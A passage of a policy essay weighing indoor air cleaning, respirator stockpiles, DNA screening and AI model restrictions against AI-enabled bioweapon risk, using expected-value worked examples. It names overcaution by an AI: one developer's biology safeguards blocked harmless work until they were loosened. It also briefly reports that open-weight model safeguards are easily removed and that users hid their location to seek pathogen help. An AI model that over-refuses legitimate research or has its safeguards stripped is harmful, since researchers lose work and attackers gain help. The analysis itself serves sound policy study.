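Putting the lamps in the riskiest places, such as badly ventilated rooms, helped more against the flu-like virus than against the Covid-like one. When lamps prevented 80 percent of transmission in a tenth of the space, targeting raised the reduction in flu-like infections from 7.1 to 12.6 percent, but the reduction in Covid-like infections only from 2.1 to 2.7 percent. Very wide coverage could prevent the flu-like epidemic, but nothing the researchers tried could prevent the Covid-like one.

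*Modelling the public-health impact of indoor air quality interventions*, a 2026 preprint, reports that wider coverage, with equipment that was 60 percent effective in 40 percent of locations, reduced the total number infected by 23.7 percent in a flu-like epidemic and by 6.3 percent in a Covid-like one.

The same mechanism affects the benefit against ordinary disease. MRC-IDE also modelled diseases that circulate every year. Multiplying coverage, effectiveness and the share of transmission outside homes gave about the right reduction for the Covid-like virus but too small a reduction for the flu-like one. Each flu infection avoided also spares the people whom that person would have infected. Cost-benefit studies that look at one building at a time may therefore understate how much flu widespread adoption would prevent. Cleaner air could then be easier to justify at level 1 than those studies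 suggest and still do little against a pandemic.

*Assessing the Dynamics and Control of Droplet- and Aerosol-Transmitted Influenza* (Smieszek, Lazzari and Salathé, 2019) modelled ordinary flu in an American high school, using data from wireless sensors that 789 pupils and staff wore for a day. If flu spread equally by close contact and through shared air, raising ventilation from 0.5 to 3 air changes an hour reduced outbreaks as much as vaccinating 50 to 60 percent of the school. Improving ventilation in a well-chosen quarter of the rooms was equivalent to vaccinating 30 to 40 percent. But the model started with one infected person and had no transmission outside school, whereas in a pandemic people would bring in new infections from home every morning.

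### The buildings that matter most in an epidemic

*Building Ventilation as an Effective Disease Intervention Strategy* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2016) describes the simulation most like a severe pandemic. The simulation covers a whole city, using data from Hong Kong to place about 7 million people in 3 million indoor spaces, and calculates the infection risk in each space with the Wells-Riley model. The imaginary disease has the infectiousness and timing of smallpox, with an R of about 4, and nobody is immune.

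| Ventilation raised to 5 air changes an hour | Share infected | Day of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 93.8% | 154 |
| Classrooms | 93.2% | 158 |
| Offices | 92.6% | 186 |
| Homes | 52.1% | 206 |
| Homes, classrooms and offices | 19.3% | 1,198 |
| Everywhere | 0.3% | 1,989 |

Raising ventilation in every classroom in the city from two air changes an hour to five prevented less than 1% of infections. Homes mattered far more because people spend so long in them and infected people isolate there. Priorities based on ordinary benefits are almost the reverse, with schools and hospitals first and homes last.

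Gao and colleagues probably overstate how much ventilation could do. They assumed the disease spreads only through shared air, with no infection from touch or from extra exposure at close range. This matters most at home, where people eat together and share beds. They also suggest that homes can reach five air changes an hour just by opening windows, which is easier in Hong Kong than in a northern winter. Even with these favourable assumptions, improving ventilation in every indoor space in the city did not stop a more contagious version of the disease, with an R of almost 6, from infecting a third of the population.

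Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, written with the health advocacy group 1Day Sooner, gives a more hopeful estimate. It estimates that ideal use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light in all American public buildings would reduce respiratory disease transmission by 30 to 75 percent, with a median of 52.5 percent. In a pandemic with an R of 3, the median reduction would lower R to about 1.4, and 53 percent of people would catch the disease instead of 94 percent. A 75 percent reduction would stop the pandemic, while a 30 percent reduction would leave R at 2.1. The range is very wide and the median is exactly its midpoint, so the median is best read as a rough guess.

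That programme goes far beyond what ordinary benefits have been shown to justify. Rethink Priorities estimates that it would cost $120 billion to $420 billion, while upgrading every American public school classroom, at the $6,000 each mentioned earlier, would cost about $15 billion. The larger programme might still be worth having. In the same report, Rethink Priorities values a 1 percent reduction in the risk of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 at $100 billion, so the programme would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by 1.2 to 4.2 percent. But this argument is at level 2 or 3, because it depends on how likely such a pandemic is.

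### What a slower pandemic is worth

Total infections understate the benefit, because hospitals are under most strain at the peak, and the peak falls by more than the total. In a simple model without an incubation period, lowering R from 3 to 2.5 reduces total infections by only 5 percent, but it reduces the share of people infectious at the peak by 22 percent, from 30 to 23 percent. MRC-IDE found the same pattern at much lower coverage, where Covid-like infections fell by 1.2 percent and their peak fell by 4.1 percent. If hospitals can treat only a small fraction of the people who fall ill at the peak, a reduction of this size saves some lives, but most patients who need a bed still will not get one.

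Slower spread also gives people more time to prepare. If each infected person passes on the pandemic virus after an average of five days, growth from 100 infections to a million takes about 42 days with an R of 3 and 50 days with an R of 2.5. The extra eight days could help a government hand out stockpiled respirators, but would make little difference to a vaccine that takes 130 days.

Wide coverage can delay an epidemic much longer. Doubling ventilation everywhere in the Hong Kong model postponed the peak by 136 days, slightly longer than the American target for delivering a vaccine. But people with the smallpox-like disease become infectious about 12 days after they catch it, so every delay in that model is longer than it would be for a virus that spreads like flu.

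Cleaner air might also make the illness milder for some people who still catch the disease, because they inhale less virus. The calculations above omit this benefit because they count only whether a person is infected. *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses*, a scientific review, calls for more studies of how the dose affects the severity of illness and notes that the relationship probably varies considerably between viruses. A planner who knows nothing about the next virus should therefore leave this possible benefit out of the estimate.

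### Combining cleaner air with other measures

A small reduction in R can turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one when other measures are also in use. Suppose a country adopts masks and rapid isolation during the pandemic with an R of 3, and each reduces transmission by 37 percent. If they work independently, R falls to 3 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 1.19, and the outbreak keeps growing. Adding the air cleaning from the worked example, which would have prevented only 5 percent of infections by itself, lowers R to 0.99, and the outbreak slowly shrinks.

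The combined effect was even larger in the Hong Kong model. Isolating most people with symptoms reduced the share infected from 94 to 72 percent, and better ventilation at home alone reduced it to 52 percent. Both measures together reduced it to under 6 percent. But the modeled disease causes a fever and a rash, so health workers can find the people who have it. Isolation would add little protection against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, like the one in the Stealth scenario.

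Some measures overlap instead of adding to each other. In *Accounting for the long-distance transmission route*, a model of disease in hospitals, ventilation reduces only infection at a distance, while masks also reduce infection at close range. If everyone on a ward wore a very good mask, ventilation would have much less virus to remove from the air.

School filters protect nobody while schools are closed. In 2020, governments closed many schools and offices, which are the buildings where most of the equipment would have been installed if it had been justified by ordinary disease. In a severe pandemic, these buildings could therefore account for a smaller share of transmission just when the equipment was most needed. Cleaner air might instead let some schools stay open. MRC-IDE similarly expects that, for the same burden of disease, restrictions could be shorter and less strict. But no government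 is likely to keep schools open during a highly lethal pandemic just because filters have reduced R from 3 to 2.5.

### Can peacetime use prepare for rapid expansion?

Another reply is that the equipment installed before a pandemic is only a starting point. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, argues that regular use in ordinary years would prepare a country to add equipment much faster than a stockpile would. Factories stay small if nobody buys their products between emergencies, and in 2020 manufacturers took many months to increase production of N95 masks. Stockpiled equipment also tends to be expensive and poorly designed, because manufacturers improve a product by learning how customers use it. A country that relied on a stockpile would have few experienced installers, and people might hesitate to use a machine they had never seen.

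Kaufman suggests that if perhaps a tenth of rooms had good air cleaning, some of the need in a severe pandemic would already be met and the rest would be easier to meet. Nobody is likely to equip that many rooms out of fear of a future pandemic, so buyers must want air cleaning for its ordinary benefits. Those benefits only have to justify enough purchases to create an industry that can supply the protection a severe pandemic would require.

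This reply matters because lamps in a tenth of the available space barely affected the Covid-like epidemic in the Imperial results. Most of the value of such coverage would have to come from later expansion, and factories might not be able to expand fast enough. If a tenth of rooms have purifiers that last ten years, factories must supply 1 percent of all rooms a year to replace them. Going from a tenth of rooms to half in three months would take 160 times that rate of production, and doing so over two years would still take 20 times. Such an industry would be far better than none, but it could equip most buildings only if the pandemic lasted for years or other measures had slowed it.

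Purifiers that are already installed could give more protection immediately if people ran them faster. In a room that already gets two air changes an hour from ventilation, the purifiers from the New South Wales trial would reduce the risk from shared air by about 60 percent in sleep mode and about 80 percent at full speed. People who reject the noise in an ordinary winter might accept it in a deadly pandemic. If half of the shared buildings in the worked example turned their purifiers up, R would fall from 2.55 to 2.4 without any new purchases.

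Portable purifiers can also be moved, unlike ceiling lamps and ventilation ducts. When schools close, officials could take theirs to hospitals, food plants and power station control rooms, whose staff can't work from home. This may be the best use of classroom purifiers in a severe pandemic, when protecting essential workers could matter more than a small change in R. It would work only if someone had planned it in advance, because headteachers won't know which sites lack clean air.

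### Suspicious convergence

Even if all these replies are right, they show only that cleaner air is useful in a severe pandemic, not that it is the best way to prepare for one. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, coined the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence" for claims that one option is best for two different purposes. Lewis imagines a man who argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his listener says she cares mainly about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and it's more likely that he makes both claims because he loves opera.

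Lewis argues that the best option for one goal is probably not the best for another, even if options that serve one tend to serve the other. When there are many good options, small differences usually make a different one best for each goal. Designers who push hard towards one goal also start to sacrifice the other. The same option is more likely to be best for both if there are few options or if the two goals are almost the same.

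Preventing colds and preventing catastrophe are different goals. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Lewis puts the threshold at which a biological event begins to threaten civilisation at roughly a tenth of humanity killed. Antibiotic resistance falls short of that even in a worst-case model, which projects 100 million deaths over 35 years. That would be a terrible public health problem, but Lewis doubts that it could endanger humanity's future. Lewis also thinks that existing biosecurity work often overlooks the largest risks and the ways they are most likely to arise.

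The two goals favor different kinds of air cleaning. A school concerned with attendance should probably choose a quiet filter, because filters, unlike ultraviolet lamps, also remove pollution. Rethink Priorities considers ultraviolet light the most promising technology for controlling pathogens, because it can supply far more equivalent air changes without noise.

The gap is wider between air cleaning and respirators. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who makes biosecurity grants, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that governments should store protective equipment for their whole populations. If the price fell to $10 and the equipment lasted 20 years, this would cost about 50 cents per person a year. The classroom purifiers in Milan cost about €14 per pupil a year, enough to keep respirators for around 30 people at that price. Reusable respirators typically cost $20 to $40 today, so the same money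 would cover 8 to 16 people if those models also lasted 20 years. Stored respirators would prevent almost no colds, but in a severe pandemic they would probably save more lives than one pupil's share of a purifier.

Suspicion of this kind is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it, and it applies only to the claim that cleaner air is the best purchase for both purposes. The no-regret argument depends on the weaker claim that cleaner air repays its cost in ordinary years and also gives some protection in a pandemic. This is much less surprising, because many ordinary infections and the most worrying pandemics both spread through indoor air.

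### When another purchase would have been better

The weaker claim isn't enough for a funder with a fixed budget. The level 1 test compares a measure with doing nothing, so it leaves out opportunity cost. A biosecurity fund that spends $10 million on school filters has $10 million less for respirators. If the filters return $2 for every dollar and respirators would have returned $5, the filters pass level 1, but the fund gets $3 less for every dollar than it would have from respirators.

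The objection fails if the money would not have gone to biosecurity anyway. When a school district buys purifiers to reduce absence, the alternative is probably a roof repair or more teaching assistants, not a national respirator stockpile. The district should compare the purifiers with those alternatives. If they improve attendance enough to be the better purchase, any protection they add in a pandemic costs the biosecurity budget nothing. The same holds for a hospital that replaces its ventilation or a developer who has to meet a building code.

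The two budgets can sometimes split the cost of a purchase. Suppose a school is willing to pay €14 per pupil a year for a quiet purifier, and a model that can clean twice as much air in an emergency costs €17. A biosecurity fund could pay the extra €3. Because the school covers the rest, the fund would only need to judge whether the additional capacity does more good in a pandemic than €3 spent on respirators. A fund could also pay for trials or for plans to move purifiers in an emergency, and leave health and education budgets to buy the machines.

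This depends on those budgets paying for the equipment, and most schools have been slow to buy it. If a biosecurity fund has to cover the whole price, it faces the full opportunity cost again. Even when somebody else pays, advocates' time is limited, and those who spend a year persuading education ministries to buy filters can't spend it persuading defence ministries to store respirators.

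## Which decisions still depend on an estimate of AI uplift?

A school district can decide whether to buy purifiers to reduce absence without considering AI, but a biosecurity fund choosing between those purifiers and respirators probably has to consider it. The two decisions differ in the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning an uncertain quantity before deciding. It is zero when no plausible answer would change the decision.

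Here the uncertain quantity is p, the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic, which AI uplift may raise. Let B(p) be a measure's yearly net benefit at that risk, and let not buying be worth zero. Then:

Value of information = average of max(0, B(p)) − max(0, average of B(p))

Someone who learns p before deciding, and buys the measure only if B(p) is positive, gets the average of max(0, B(p)). Someone who has to decide without knowing p gets max(0, average of B(p)). Both averages cover every value of p that the decision-maker thinks possible, weighted by its probability. If a measure passes level 1, B(p) is at least zero even when p is zero, and it stays at least zero as p rises, provided the measure doesn't make attacks more likely or more harmful. Both people should then buy the measure and get the same result, so knowing p in advance has no value.

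### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and would cut deaths by 10 percent in an epidemic that would otherwise kill 100,000 people. If each death prevented is worth $10 million, the 10,000 lives saved are worth $100 billion. At a 0.3 percent yearly risk of such an epidemic, the median in both forecasting surveys, this benefit averages $0.3 billion a year. At 1.5 percent, the experts' median if AI matched a top team of virologists, it averages $1.5 billion a year.

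| Ordinary benefit a year | Total benefit at 0.3% | Total benefit at 1.5% | Decision at a cost of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.7 billion | Buy at either risk |
| $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.9 billion | Buy only if the risk is above 0.6% |

With an ordinary benefit of $0.4 billion, the measure falls $0.6 billion short of its cost. It breaks even if the risk is 0.6 percent.

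If a funder thinks risks of 0.3 and 1.5 percent are equally likely, buying the measure with the smaller ordinary benefit loses $300 million a year at the lower risk and gains $900 million at the higher, for an average gain of $300 million. A funder who knew the true risk would buy the measure only at the higher risk, for an average gain of $450 million. Knowing the true risk is therefore worth $150 million a year. It would be worth the most, $225 million, to a funder who gave the higher risk a one-in-four chance, because that funder would expect the same return from buying as from not buying. For the measure with the larger ordinary benefit, knowing the true risk is worth nothing because it would not change the decision.

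The funder needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 0.6 percent, so even the fivefold difference between 0.1 and 0.5 percent doesn't affect this decision. After Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, forecasters' median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, which would not have changed a typical forecaster's choice. If 25 percent of novices had succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median would have been 0.7 percent, which would have changed that choice. A new trial could therefore be worth paying for, even though the last one would not have changed this purchase.

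The severity of an epidemic matters as much as its probability. In the example, the measure is worth buying if expected deaths exceed 600 a year, equivalent to a 0.6 percent annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Righetti's model of lone attackers has central estimates of 2,000 deaths a year without the assumed AI system and 14,000 with it. Both are high mainly because the model's epidemics typically kill millions. On those central estimates, the measure is worth buying whether or not AI adds to the risk. But the range without AI starts at 146 deaths a year, so a reader who relies on the low end might still reject the measure.

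The example also leaves out natural pandemics. Gopal and colleagues estimate that a natural pandemic that kills at least a million people occurs about once every 33 years. If the measure also cut those deaths by 10 percent, it would save an average of $30 billion a year, 20 to 100 times the catastrophe benefit in the example. An estimate of AI uplift is therefore most likely to determine whether a measure is justified if the measure does little against natural outbreaks, as with controls on DNA orders or AI models.

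### How much, how fast and instead of what

Even when a measure passes level 1, the decision about how much of it to buy can depend on p. Suppose the funder has bought the version with $1.2 billion of ordinary benefit and is thinking of doubling the programme. The most suitable buildings already have the equipment, so a second $1 billion a year brings only $0.2 billion in ordinary benefit and prevents another 8 percent of epidemic deaths. This expansion is worth $0.44 billion if p is 0.3 percent and $1.4 billion if p is 1.5 percent. It breaks even at 1 percent, so the funder needs an estimate of p to decide on the expansion, though not to justify the original programme.

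The estimate can also matter when a fund can afford only one of two measures. For example, a rival to the no-regret measure might cost the same $1 billion and have an ordinary benefit of only $0.1 billion, but cut epidemic deaths by 20 percent. At a risk of 0.3 percent, the rival is worth $0.7 billion and the no-regret measure $1.5 billion. At 1.5 percent, the rival is worth $3.1 billion and the no-regret measure $2.7 billion. The fund should switch to the rival when the risk exceeds 1.1 percent, even though the no-regret measure would repay its cost at any risk.

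How fast to act depends on whether the funder can stop later. Take the measure with $0.4 billion of ordinary benefit again, and suppose that research will reveal the true risk in a year. If the funder pays year by year, it should start now and cancel if the risk turns out to be low, because the first year brings an average gain of $0.3 billion. If the funder must pay ten years' costs in advance, buying now gains an average of $3 billion, while waiting a year and buying only if the risk is high gains an average of $4.5 billion. These figures ignore discounting, but they show why more research may be justified before a large irreversible purchase than before a yearly contract.

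### Five real decisions

The policies that governments and companies are considering differ greatly in how much they depend on an estimate of AI uplift. The ratings in this table are the author's judgements.

| Decision | Need for an estimate of AI uplift | What the estimate could change |
|---|---|---|
| Building standards for indoor air | Very low | Extra capacity for emergencies |
| Preparedness for natural pandemics | Low | The size and speed of the programme |
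| Large respirator stockpiles | Moderate | How many respirators, and of what quality |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Moderate | How advanced the screening must be |
| Restrictions on AI models | High | Whether to restrict a model at all, and how tightly |

Building standards depend least on an estimate of AI uplift. A rule requiring schools to run their ventilation properly is probably justified by its ordinary benefits. Ducts can last thirty years, so a forecast of what AI will do in 2028 would be a poor basis for designing them. An estimate might matter for a rule requiring spare ventilation capacity for emergencies, since few buildings would use that capacity in a normal winter.

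Preparedness for natural pandemics, including disease surveillance and the capacity to make vaccines quickly, mostly belongs at level 2. A higher risk of attack might justify a larger programme or an earlier start, but a moderate programme should be worth having anyway.

The four-pillars proposal suggests buying 30 million respirators for essential workers. Buying one for each of about 340 million Americans, at $20 to $40 each and with ten years in storage, would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion a year. That is close to the cost in the worked example, but with almost no ordinary benefit. At $1 billion a year, the respirators would need to save about 3,300 American lives in each natural pandemic. That seems achievable given that Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, although the count must exclude lives that cheap disposable masks or a smaller stockpile would save. The case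 for the most protective models rests largely on pandemics worse than Covid-19, where the risk of attack matters more.

Justifying DNA-synthesis screening requires an estimate of the risk of attack, but perhaps not of how much AI adds to it. Suppose a screening system costs $100 million a year and stops one in ten attacks that would each kill 100,000 people. It breaks even if the yearly risk of such an attack is 0.1 percent. If half of the forecasters' 0.3 percent comes from attacks and the rest from accidents, the risk of attack is 0.15 percent, and screening is worth its cost without any further increase from AI. But a quarter of the forecasters in the later survey put the whole risk at 0.005 percent or less, which is too low to justify screening.

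AI matters more to the choice of screening method. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences would not be enough if people could easily design new organisms. It says that ability was considerably beyond the best AI systems at the time of writing, though possibly closer than it seems. If a government expects such designs soon, it has more reason to pay for software that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

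Decisions about restricting AI models depend most on the estimate of AI uplift, because restrictions can reduce only the risk that AI adds. If AI raises the yearly risk of a 100,000-death epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, the increase costs an average of $12 billion a year. Restrictions that prevented a tenth of that would be worth $1.2 billion a year. If AI adds no risk, restrictions would have no benefit and would still burden scientists.

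### When a developer cannot rule out uplift

AI developers have to decide on restrictions before anyone has a good estimate of how much a model adds to biological risk. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model that can search the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI rated it "High" in biology, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and calls the rating precautionary.

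The available evidence was mixed. Seven outside specialists tried a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. But they expected that beginners would also need laboratory skill and judgement, and thought the model's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months.

OpenAI was cautious mainly because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it feared that a series of small improvements could cross it without any single one looking important. In the worked example, if four successive models each raised the yearly risk by a fifth, the risk would go from 0.3 to 0.62 percent, just past the point where the decision changes. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it might never see a reason to act.

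Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model, which OpenAI had rated High, without safeguards such as refusing suspicious requests and passing some to experts for review. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the same precaution to other developers. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.5 Instant High as well, the first model in its Instant series to receive that rating.

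Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making weapons that already exist in some form, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and reports weaknesses that limit its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Even so, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two other recent models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

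In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can provide serious uplift without reaching the threshold.

Writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping attackers to replacing world-leading specialists. A model could significantly help attackers without being able to replace those specialists, so the new threshold is harder to meet and may trigger precautions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the changes to its policy. The group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence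 on Mythos 5.1, a later model, and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. It also raised the issue of Anthropic's dependence on labor-intensive evaluations, which are hard to repeat for every release.

Both companies act on the possibility of uplift without having proved it. This can be sensible, but only if the safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Suppose that each year the safeguards cost researchers $200 million in delayed or abandoned work, and would prevent $1.2 billion in expected harm if the uplift were real. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the uplift is real exceeds one in six. A developer that cannot rule out uplift therefore still needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is.

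Safeguards against AI uplift can also impede legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent in August because the system was stopping too much harmless work. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. Organisations can apply for verified access if the safeguards on Opus 5.5 impede their research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). If verification works, restrictions impede less legitimate research without everyone getting the same access, so a smaller chance of uplift is enough to justify them.

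### Is AI the wrong place to intervene?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that governments should control laboratory equipment and materials rather than AI models. His two main arguments were that there was little evidence of uplift and that anyone with the expertise and equipment to make a new weapon probably wouldn't need AI. For the first, he cited a RAND experiment in which teams with a language model planned hypothetical attacks no better than teams with only the internet.

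Ball also argues that rules on software are hard to enforce. Software is easy to copy, and a model that only a leading company can build today may be cheap to reproduce in a year or two. His example is a French company's free model that matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a quarter of the size. An attacker would ignore any rule about which models to use, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous software from everyone would have to censor the internet. DNA-synthesis machines are easier to track because they are physical and specialised. Ball therefore favours mandatory screening of DNA orders, export controls on the machines, and identity checks at data centres and at laboratories that run experiments by remote control.

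Evidence since 2024 has weakened the first argument. In its July 2026 update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model. But a better plan does not show that someone could make the weapon, and Active Site's trial found no clear advantage for people using AI in the laboratory.

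The enforcement argument has held up better. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, describes tests of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The models were nearly as capable as the leading ones, and their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* adds that the most important tools for biological design are specialised models, built with a fraction of the resources behind Claude or GPT. Safeguards on chatbots don't cover these models. The article also describes DNA synthesis as the clearest point of intervention.

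In the worked example, however, a restriction can be useful without stopping most attackers. If AI adds $12 billion a year in expected harm and nine out of ten attackers switch to an open-weight model, restrictions on the other models still prevent $1.2 billion of that harm. They are a bad idea only if AI adds little risk, if almost every attacker can get around them, or if they obstruct a lot of valuable research. Ball believed some version of all three, but judging each one requires an estimate about AI.

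The physical controls he prefers also fail level 1, but they work whether or not an attacker uses AI. A government that is confident about the risk of attack but not about uplift therefore has a good reason to start with DNA screening, though this doesn't show that safeguards on models are worthless.

### RAND's layers of defence

RAND's strategy of August 2026 combines both kinds of control with several others, on the principle that no single measure will stop everybody. It has nine parts. RAND divides them as follows:

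- Three limit who can obtain hazardous knowledge and AI tools. They include protections for open-source models and programmes that let only approved users work with sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of customers and of materials that could contribute to a weapon.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, finding out who was responsible, and rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

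They are combined because attackers differ. A person with little money or training may give up if a model refuses to help or a DNA company rejects an order. A state programme can get round both, but it may fear being caught. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* also summarises the strategy's point that separate companies may each see only one ambiguous sign. Together the signs could form a clear pattern, but only if a central organisation collects them.

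Each added layer of protection prevents less harm than the one before. If each layer independently stops 30 percent of the attempts that reach it, four layers together stop 76 percent. At a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, the expected annual loss from epidemics that kill 100,000 people is $15 billion. The first layer prevents $4.5 billion of this, the fourth about $1.5 billion and the ninth less than $0.3 billion. If each layer costs $1 billion a year, the fourth is worth its cost but the ninth is not. At a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, the first layer prevents only $0.9 billion, which is less than its cost. Because this calculation includes no ordinary benefits from the layers, both whether to start and how many layers to add depend on the risk estimate.

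In a RAND (2026) podcast, Guerra discusses the strategy's focus on much larger disasters, at least ten times as bad as Covid-19, which killed about 7 million people by official counts. If the measure in the worked example cut 70 million deaths by 10 percent, a much smaller yearly risk, less than one in 100,000, would be enough to make up its $0.6 billion shortfall. But nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million. Valuing each of 70 million deaths at $10 million also gives a total several times the size of the world economy, so the calculation is no longer a sensible guide to what society could pay.

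Some of the nine parts can avoid this problem. Guerra points out that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, so a natural virus has already caused a disaster on the scale RAND considers. Early warning and rapid response would help against another such pandemic, and a government could pay for both at level 2. Finding out who carried out an attack, monitoring chatbots and restricting biological data would not help against a natural virus, so the case for them depends on deliberate attacks, accidents in secret programmes or both.

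Monitoring could also help show how many people want to cause an epidemic, which laboratory trials cannot. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users concealed their country while asking Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These users may not have been planning attacks, and they may have had other reasons for hiding where they were. But a careful record of such cases across several companies would give forecasters some evidence about intent, which they now mostly guess at.

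Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that AI has not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds in biology. If that is right, RAND's strategy is mainly preparation for models that don't exist yet. Axios also raises the concern that the strategy could hinder science, since RAND would protect some of the biological tools and data that researchers use to find new drugs. In response, Guerra proposes tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive datasets.

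### Could resilience become an excuse?

*Deterrence by Resilience*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, bases a national strategy on resilience, the ability to limit the harm from an outbreak, whatever caused it. Resilience can deter attackers by leading them to expect that they would achieve little. If the measure in the worked example, which cuts deaths by 10 percent, also persuaded one attacker in ten to give up, expected deaths would fall by 19 percent. The version with $0.4 billion of ordinary benefit would then break even at a yearly risk of 0.32 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Such deterrence is plausible for a state that weighs potential gains against losses, but less so for a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and has no better alternative.

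Resilience could also have the opposite effect if it made developers or governments less careful. A company under pressure to release a model might argue that society can now cope with misuse, and a legislator might agree that rules are unnecessary. Another Belfer Center report describes American safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary, so a company that accepted this argument could often relax them.

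A modest loss of caution would be enough to cancel a measure's protection. If a measure cut deaths by 10 percent but complacency raised the yearly risk from 0.3 to 0.33 percent, expected deaths would be about the same as without it. Even the measure with $1.2 billion of ordinary benefit would do net harm if complacency raised the risk above about 0.36 percent. The level 1 assumption that protection against attacks is worth zero or more would then be false for that measure.

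Such complacency is possible, but there seems to be no recorded case of it. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August to reduce false alarms, not because of better air filtration. A company also seems very unlikely to take more risks because air filters had reduced colds in schools. Complacency seems more likely after a large, well-publicised programme that officials have presented as the answer to AI-enabled pandemics. A government can reduce the danger by judging safeguards on models separately, without treating the filters as a reason to relax them.

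Restrictions can encourage complacency too. A minister who believes AI companies have the problem under control may see no reason to stockpile respirators, even though model safeguards offer no protection against a natural virus. Guerra also doubts the safeguards would slow a sophisticated state programme.

### Slow defences and fast models

Defences can take years to build, while new AI models arrive every few months. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says models got better at helping with weapons planning in "mere months". In its strategy, RAND urges governments to invest early for this reason.

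Whether to start a measure now can depend on when AI will raise the risk. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.3 percent today and a new generation of AI will one day raise it to 1.5 percent. The measure with $0.4 billion of ordinary benefit takes three years to set up, and its costs begin when it starts running. It loses $0.3 billion for each year it runs before the increase and gains $0.9 billion for each year it runs afterward. A funder who waits for the increase before starting goes three years without the measure and forgoes $2.7 billion. Running the measure nine years too early would lose the same amount. Starting now is therefore better if the increase comes within twelve years (three years of setup plus nine years at a loss).

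This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't remove the need for an estimate. Somebody who expects the increase in twenty years, or thinks it will probably never come, should wait. Test scores that improve within months don't prove that the risk of an epidemic is rising as fast. The date makes no difference for the measure with $1.2 billion of ordinary benefit, because every year of delay loses at least $0.2 billion even if nobody ever attacks.

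A shorter set-up time makes waiting less dangerous. If the measure could be ready in one year instead of three, the funder could wait unless it expected the increase within four years. Detailed planning can shorten set-up at little cost. In May 2026 RAND and Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, asked 15 specialists to turn proposed defences into practical plans. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* records their findings for each defence, including the resources it needs, what it depends on and how to measure success. A government could do much of this planning before deciding whether to pay for the defence.

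Planning early is harder when the design of a defence depends on the threat. According to the summary of RAND's 2025 workshop, scientists and officials don't fully understand what leading models can do or how much biological harm they might enable, which hampers work on defences. A screening system has to recognise dangerous designs, so its builders need to know much more about the designs AI could produce than the builders of an air filter do.

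Safeguards on a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's own computers, can be changed after release. Anthropic, for example, changed its biology restrictions on Fable 5 about two months after releasing the model. A developer can therefore start with strict safeguards, track how many harmless requests they block, and relax them if better trials show little uplift. The main harm from a few months of caution is delayed research.

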